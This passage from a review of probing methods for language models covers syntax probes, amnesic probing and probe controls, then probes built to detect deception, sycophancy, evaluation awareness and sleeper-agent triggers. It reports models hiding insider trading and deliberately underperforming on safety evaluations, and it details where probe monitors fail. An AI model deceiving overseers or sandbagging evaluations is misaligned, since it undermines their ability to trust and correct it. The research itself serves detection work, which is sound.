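Hewitt and Manning conclude that both models implicitly embed entire syntax trees in the geometry of their vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) questioned whether the new training method was needed. It kept the matrix $B$, with the same number of parameters, but trained it with the loss of a standard parser. This loss is the total predicted distance along the true tree's edges minus the total for the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees coincide. The parser therefore only has to get the tree right, not the distance between every pair of words, as the structural probe must.

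On multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the average gap in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

As they point out, each method did better at what it was trained to do. They tentatively prefer UUAS because parsing researchers understand it well. The embedding claim is about distances between all pairs of words, so the parser's lead isn't evidence against it. The lead does show that a UUAS score depends heavily on the training loss, even with the same vectors and probe size.

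A more serious worry is that the probes pick up meaning as well as grammar. In "the dog chased the ball", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained both kinds of probe on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They kept each sentence's syntax tree but replaced its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords of the same grammatical form, so "The dogs chase a ball" might become "The plonks thrave a sprill".

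They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI. The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline made of fixed word vectors and word positions. The structural probe did worse. Its distance correlation on BERT had been 0.078 higher than a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence's length, and this lead fell 53% to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

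So the probes rely partly on meaning. But the experiment doesn't show how much syntax the models encode. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that performance may have dropped partly because the probes were never trained on nonsense. These words also appeared rarely or never in the models' training data, so their vectors may be worse for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Syntax probes on newer models

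In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links the probes miss. They trained probes on BERT-large and on two models with seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were much less accurate when the linked words were far apart or deep in the tree. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, accuracy on the subject–verb link fell by about 40 percentage points at a distance of only three words.

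The predictability of the words made little difference. This can be reconciled with the Jabberwocky result, because even an unexpected real word has a familiar meaning and part of speech, which a made-up word lacks.

The probes also made errors when another noun came between subject and verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Stanford NLP had shown four examples in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite intervening nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found the problem somewhat milder in BERT, perhaps because it uses the words both before and after a given word. Their probes still recovered far more links overall than a baseline based on word distance.

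In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) broke UUAS down by grammatical relation in five models. Probes did best on relations with fairly fixed wording, such as passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses. In BERT-base, three properties explained about 74% of the variation among 42 relations: the average distance between the linked words (on a log scale), the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words (the words that the others depend on). If the probes were detecting a fully abstract notion of "subject" or "object", the diversity of the head words shouldn't matter much.

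There is also evidence of structure beyond these surface cues. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and applied them to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb are one edge apart in all three trees. But in every model, at most layers, the probe put them farther apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. Chen and Chin connect this to phase theory, a branch of generative grammar in which sentences are built in self-contained chunks. Word distance could explain the result for the second question, where "to" comes between the two words, but not for the third, where they are adjacent, just as they are in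 the first.

A simpler explanation for the third might be that "he" is more clearly a subject than "him". To rule out such cues, Chen and Chin kept the sentence unchanged and replaced only the internal vector of the main verb ("think", for example) with one from another condition. Their theory predicts that this will move two pairs of words in opposite directions, which it did in 8 of the 13 models. This is decent evidence for the theory, but less uniform than the original pattern.

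This evidence doesn't show whether a model with a clearer tree is better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning co-wrote, compared probe scores with accuracy on BLiMP in 32 models. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Structural-probe UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

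On some of the hardest BLiMP sets, they also checked whether the probe had found the link that the test depends on, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success on the minimal pair only 40–60% of the time. This is a problem for using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because the model could use syntax stored in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

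In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes that judged single sentences generally did worse than a comparison of the model's own probabilities for the two sentences in each pair. When the probes also compared pairs, they did up to 13.4% worse in small models, but the gap closed as models got larger, and probes on some large models did up to 6.9% better. A probe that beats the model's own predictions may have found information that the model doesn't fully use.

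### Properties a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help. They built similar control datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

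They then probed for the property. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states, the accuracies were:

| Property | Ordinary training data (%) | Property never varies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The probe couldn't have succeeded by memorizing word types, the shortcut that control tasks measure, because the key words in its test sentences never appeared in its training sentences.

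Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. On the full training data, starting from random vectors instead cut tense accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to rule out hidden uses for the property. They trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at random into half the strings. Probes could still tell which strings contained a *c* well above chance. Probe accuracy fell when the network had smaller vectors, which suggests that the network retained the useless information partly because it had spare capacity.

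### Amnesic probing

An intervention tests use more directly, by changing a representation to see whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's final vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
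2. Delete from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

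| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

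Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to need at that point, because removing them did no harm. The best evidence that the model uses a property is for part of speech, where removal did far more harm than removing random directions.

Accuracy starts so high in these figures because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the starting accuracy was 57.0%. Removing coarse part of speech reduced it to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. On conjunctions it fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

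Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but their evidence is weak. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. When the words were hidden, the procedure removed all the information in the vectors, and accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal.

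### Deleting one direction and refitting the probe

A common shortcut is to train one probe, delete the single direction it found and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* shows why this is a poor test of whether the model needed the information. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy.

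If the rest of the model uses the second copy, its accuracy won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need $y$. If it uses the first copy, its accuracy will collapse. The collapse would show that the model depends on that direction, but not that it had lost access to $y$, which is still in the layer.

The remedy is to train a new probe after the deletion. The paper does this for small networks of several designs on three tasks: parity, tracking the depth of nested brackets, and combining rearrangements of three objects. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

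On parity and rearrangements, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. When directions were removed repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, they lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. They lost at most 3.9% when equally many random directions were removed, which shows that they had depended on the information the probes found.

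The results were similar for two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. Removing 256 of 768 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while removing random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. A linear probe could usually still recover some of the information afterward, so removing all of it might have reduced accuracy further. The comparison was less clear on the bracket task, because removing random directions reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy by 41.8%.

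Repeated removal also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, since it targets only what linear probes can read. In one parity run on a small Mamba network, removing 23 directions lowered a newly trained probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network still solved the task as well as before, possibly by using a non-linear encoding of the count that the probes couldn't detect.

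## Probes for truthfulness and deception in alignment research

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend, and they probe language models because a model's text can mislead. Models sometimes deceive users without being told to, for example to conceal something unethical they did earlier. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve this because, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, that reasoning isn't always faithful to what happens inside the model. If the model's representations contain evidence of a lie that isn't apparent from its text, a probe could detect it, using a small fraction of the compute needed to run a second model as a monitor.

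Detecting falsehood is different from detecting deception. A model that mistakenly names Sydney as the capital of Australia isn't being deceptive, and a true but carefully chosen statement can deceive.

### Early truthfulness probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's hidden vectors to predict whether a statement was true. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail when statements are changed in simple ways, for example by negation.

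A probe could fail on negated sentences if it had learned only which words tend to occur together in true sentences. It would accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Rome is the capital of France", but it would get both wrong once someone added "not". Testing it on more sentences without negation would not expose the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's result doesn't prove that the probes used this cue, but a probe that detected truth itself should have handled negation.

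### Detecting strategic deception

Later work reports most results as AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a cutoff for what counts as deceptive.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained the probes on simple pairs in which the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) called for an honest assistant in one case and a deceptive one in the other. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately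 did badly on safety evaluations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

Even so, they consider the performance insufficient for a robust defense. One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of a million responses the probe would catch 950 to 990 deceptive ones and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The 1% false alarm rate was also measured on chat unrelated to deception, and honest answers in situations that might lead a model to lie could set off more false alarms.

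### Where the probes stop working

Bajwa and Poesio trained similar probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 306 true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Each fact appeared as a reply, once after an "honest" system prompt and once after a "deceptive" one. They cut off the last five words of each reply, so that it could still end truthfully or not, and gave the probes only the vectors for the rest.

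They also built probes for high-stakes conversations and for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The table gives the best AUROC among five probes in each case, which flatters the results a little:

| Behavior | Held-out data of the same kind | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
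| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

Of the two deception tests, AI Liar has 54 examples and changes only the system prompt between the honest and deceptive versions, as in the training data. The question and answer stay the same, word for word. Roleplaying has 742 examples and changes only the answer, keeping the same system prompt and question.

A probe could do well on AI Liar without detecting deception, because the vectors for the answer depend on everything before it and can carry information about the system prompt. A probe that had learned to recognize prompts that set up a lie would score well on the training data and on AI Liar, but that cue wouldn't help on Roleplaying. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

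Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size is also a factor, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Caught in the Act*. They trained linear probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions of the larger models trained to reason at length.

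But size may not explain the whole gap. When McKenzie and colleagues tested one high-stakes probe design on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, its AUROC rose from 0.887 to 0.916, much less than the gap of about 0.26 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer to probe differently, so a test that changed only model size would be more convincing.

Their sycophancy result has a similar weakness. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, but so does a reply that agrees because the user is right. Such honest agreements made up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure how well the probes distinguished the two kinds of agreement, so the AUROC may partly reflect repetition of the user's claim.

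They also added the probes' directions to the model's vectors. On AI Liar, adding the direction from an accurate logistic regression probe made the model slightly *less* likely to judge a transcript deceptive. A direction computed as a difference of averages made it slightly more likely. Another model rated how deceptive the replies were on a ten-point scale, and none of the directions changed its ratings by more than 1.4 points. So a direction can detect deception well on a test set but have little influence on whether the model deceives.

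An experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger such as a particular year appears, gives another reason to be cautious about interpreting a high AUROC. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between a model's average vectors for yes and no answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, the detector identified triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. They attribute this to the large distance between the triggered and ordinary vectors, which let many different directions separate them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents danger.

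### Why control tasks don't carry over

Control tasks suit properties of words, but deception is a property of a whole statement or exchange. Statements and exchanges rarely recur, so if each one had its own random label, every probe would score at chance on held-out data.

Keeping the random labels on word types wouldn't help much either. It would measure how well a probe memorizes words, but the main worry about a deception probe is that it detects something correlated with deception, such as a system prompt that mentions lying.

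Random labels can't distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that recognizes a cue such as the system prompt, because they break the label's link to both. If both probes scored 1.0 on the real task, both would score about 0.5 with shuffled labels, so their selectivity would look equally excellent.

### Random labels with a structure to learn

The shuffled labels in *Refit the Probe* don't test for cues that vary along with the real label. On the bracket task, for instance, control accuracy stayed at about 24.2%, the level expected from position alone. That result helps rule out a leak, but not cues of this kind.

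*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives the probe something it can learn. The real task is to predict whether a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the correct answer when researchers insert it into a run that answers directly. Positions recur in every chain of reasoning, so a fixed random label for each position works much like a label for each word type. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was:

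| Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 |

The score of 0.615 shows that a probe can partly infer the position from the vector and use it. Neither control comes close to the real score, so position alone can't explain the probe's success, but other cues could. For example, shuffling labels within a position also mixes up which questions succeed, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat this control too.

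A deception study could use a control task if its data contained a recurring cue that might affect the probe's results. For example, with many examples of each of several scenarios, researchers could assign each scenario a random label and measure how much recognizing the scenario improved the probe's accuracy.

### Testing for correlated cues

Another approach is to measure how well a suspected cue predicts the labels on its own. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studies whether probes can detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. The probe tells suspect questions apart from questions the model hasn't seen, and it might succeed only because the two sets differ in style. Braun therefore uses random labels to check for leaks and trains a classifier on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters.

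Braun found that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can produce frequent false alarms. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest difference at any layer should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the useful ones harder to find, so the classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

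Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If $A_\ell$ is its accuracy at layer $\ell$, $A_{\text{surface}}$ is the surface classifier's accuracy, and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\text{surface}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell.$$

The surface score cancels out, so the number of features no longer matters. But surface cues can be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for that, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ in style and measures the same pattern between them. On real models this correction was very noisy, varying 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic did under random labels. After Braun allowed for the noise, the *p*-value of the one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

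A surface classifier can only rule out cues it can detect, and its result depends on the text it is given. On AI Liar, a classifier given only the answers would score exactly 0.5, because the honest and deceptive answers are identical. A classifier also given the system prompts might do much better, and the probe has indirect access to those prompts.

If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a specific cue, they can build test data in which that cue is useless. A second control in *Refit the Probe* does this for a task with two types of bracket, where the probe must identify the innermost bracket still open. A classifier that only counted symbols got 75.5% right. The paper then used a test set matched on those counts and on the last four symbols, and a classifier using them scored exactly 50%. The probe still scored 96.1% on the third layer of transformers trained to predict the bracket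 type, but it scored 54.3% on transformers trained to predict only the depth of nesting. The Roleplaying dataset works on the same principle, since its honest and deceptive examples share a system prompt. Matching completely removes the chosen cues but leaves any that researchers did not think of.

### Directions computed from prompts

To build many alignment probes, researchers average a model's vectors over two contrasting sets of prompts and use the difference between the averages as the probe's direction, without training on labeled test examples. Such a probe has little capacity to memorize, but researchers still have to choose the prompts.

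Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how prompt wording affects probes for evaluation awareness, or whether a model's vectors differ when it faces a test rather than ordinary use. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task text. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the contrast. The choice of wording could therefore have determined whether a researcher concluded that larger models are more or less aware of being tested.

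The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the average similarity was 0.37. Deception probes trained on "honest" and "deceptive" system prompts depend on a similar choice of wording.

The test data had a problem as well. A classifier that only counted words could tell its two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993, so nearly any direction related to the format of the prompts might score well. Noël therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea to directions that aren't trained. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the vectors for the two prompts in pair $i$, the control direction is

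$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts and the calculation stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently from one kind of prompt to the other.

These studies score a direction by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, using the layer where that distance is largest, so even a meaningless direction gets many chances to score well. In eight comparisons with published scores for four models, the control directions reached 70–116% of the published value and exceeded it in two. If a probe clearly beats this control, luck and an easy test set cannot fully explain its score. The probe may still be detecting the wording of the prompts, so Noël recommends testing many wordings as well.

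### When a failed probe is informative

These controls all concern probes that succeed. When a probe fails, the property may be absent or the test may have been too weak to find it.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when the second explanation is plausible for probes of social bias. Their starting point is that probes separate pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" almost perfectly, but that most real sentences contain no such marker. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts with a marker and $s$ the distance between the two groups of marked vectors, relative to the spread within each group. If the vectors in each group follow a normal distribution, and unmarked texts carry no information, the best possible AUROC is

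$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The three terms cover the cases where both texts in a randomly chosen pair have a marker, where only one does, and where neither does and the probe has to guess. If 30% of texts have markers, the AUROC can't exceed 0.755 however far apart the groups are. Under these assumptions the limit applies to non-linear probes too.

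With a limited sample, a low score may not be distinguishable from chance at all. Hai and Li estimate the smallest share of marked texts that a test with $n$ examples can reliably detect as

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt n}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the false-alarm rate $\delta$ and the acceptable chance $\gamma$ of missing a real effect. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, they add up to about 2.49. If $s = 1$, a test with 400 examples needs markers in about 25% of texts, and one with 1,600 needs them in about 13%. Hai and Li argue that if fewer texts contain markers, an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

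(The approximation works when the two groups overlap a good deal. For explicit demographic markers, Hai and Li measured separations of 8 or more. At $s = 8$ with 100 examples, half in each class, it gives a threshold of about 6%, but the full AUROC formula gives about 16%.)

Mislabeled examples could also distort tests of deception probes. If many of the responses labeled deceptive are honest mistakes, those mistakes may lack whatever internal sign of deception real lies have, and a probe could score near chance even though it detects the lies well.

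A probe can also fail because its label doesn't mean the same thing in every example. In the chain-of-thought experiments, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of only 0.52 on a set of yes-or-no questions about causation. Directions built separately for each question from the same vectors raised the model's accuracy from 56% to 86%. One possible reason is that a vector that leads to the right answer favors "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, so no single direction could work for all of them. The gain shows that the vectors contained something relevant that the probe missed, though it doesn't show that the model knew the answers, since the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions.

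When a probe fails to detect a property, a direct check is to run the same test where the property is known to be present. Braun did this with models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, and the test found no significant contamination in those either. A negative result from this test is therefore weak evidence that another model is uncontaminated.
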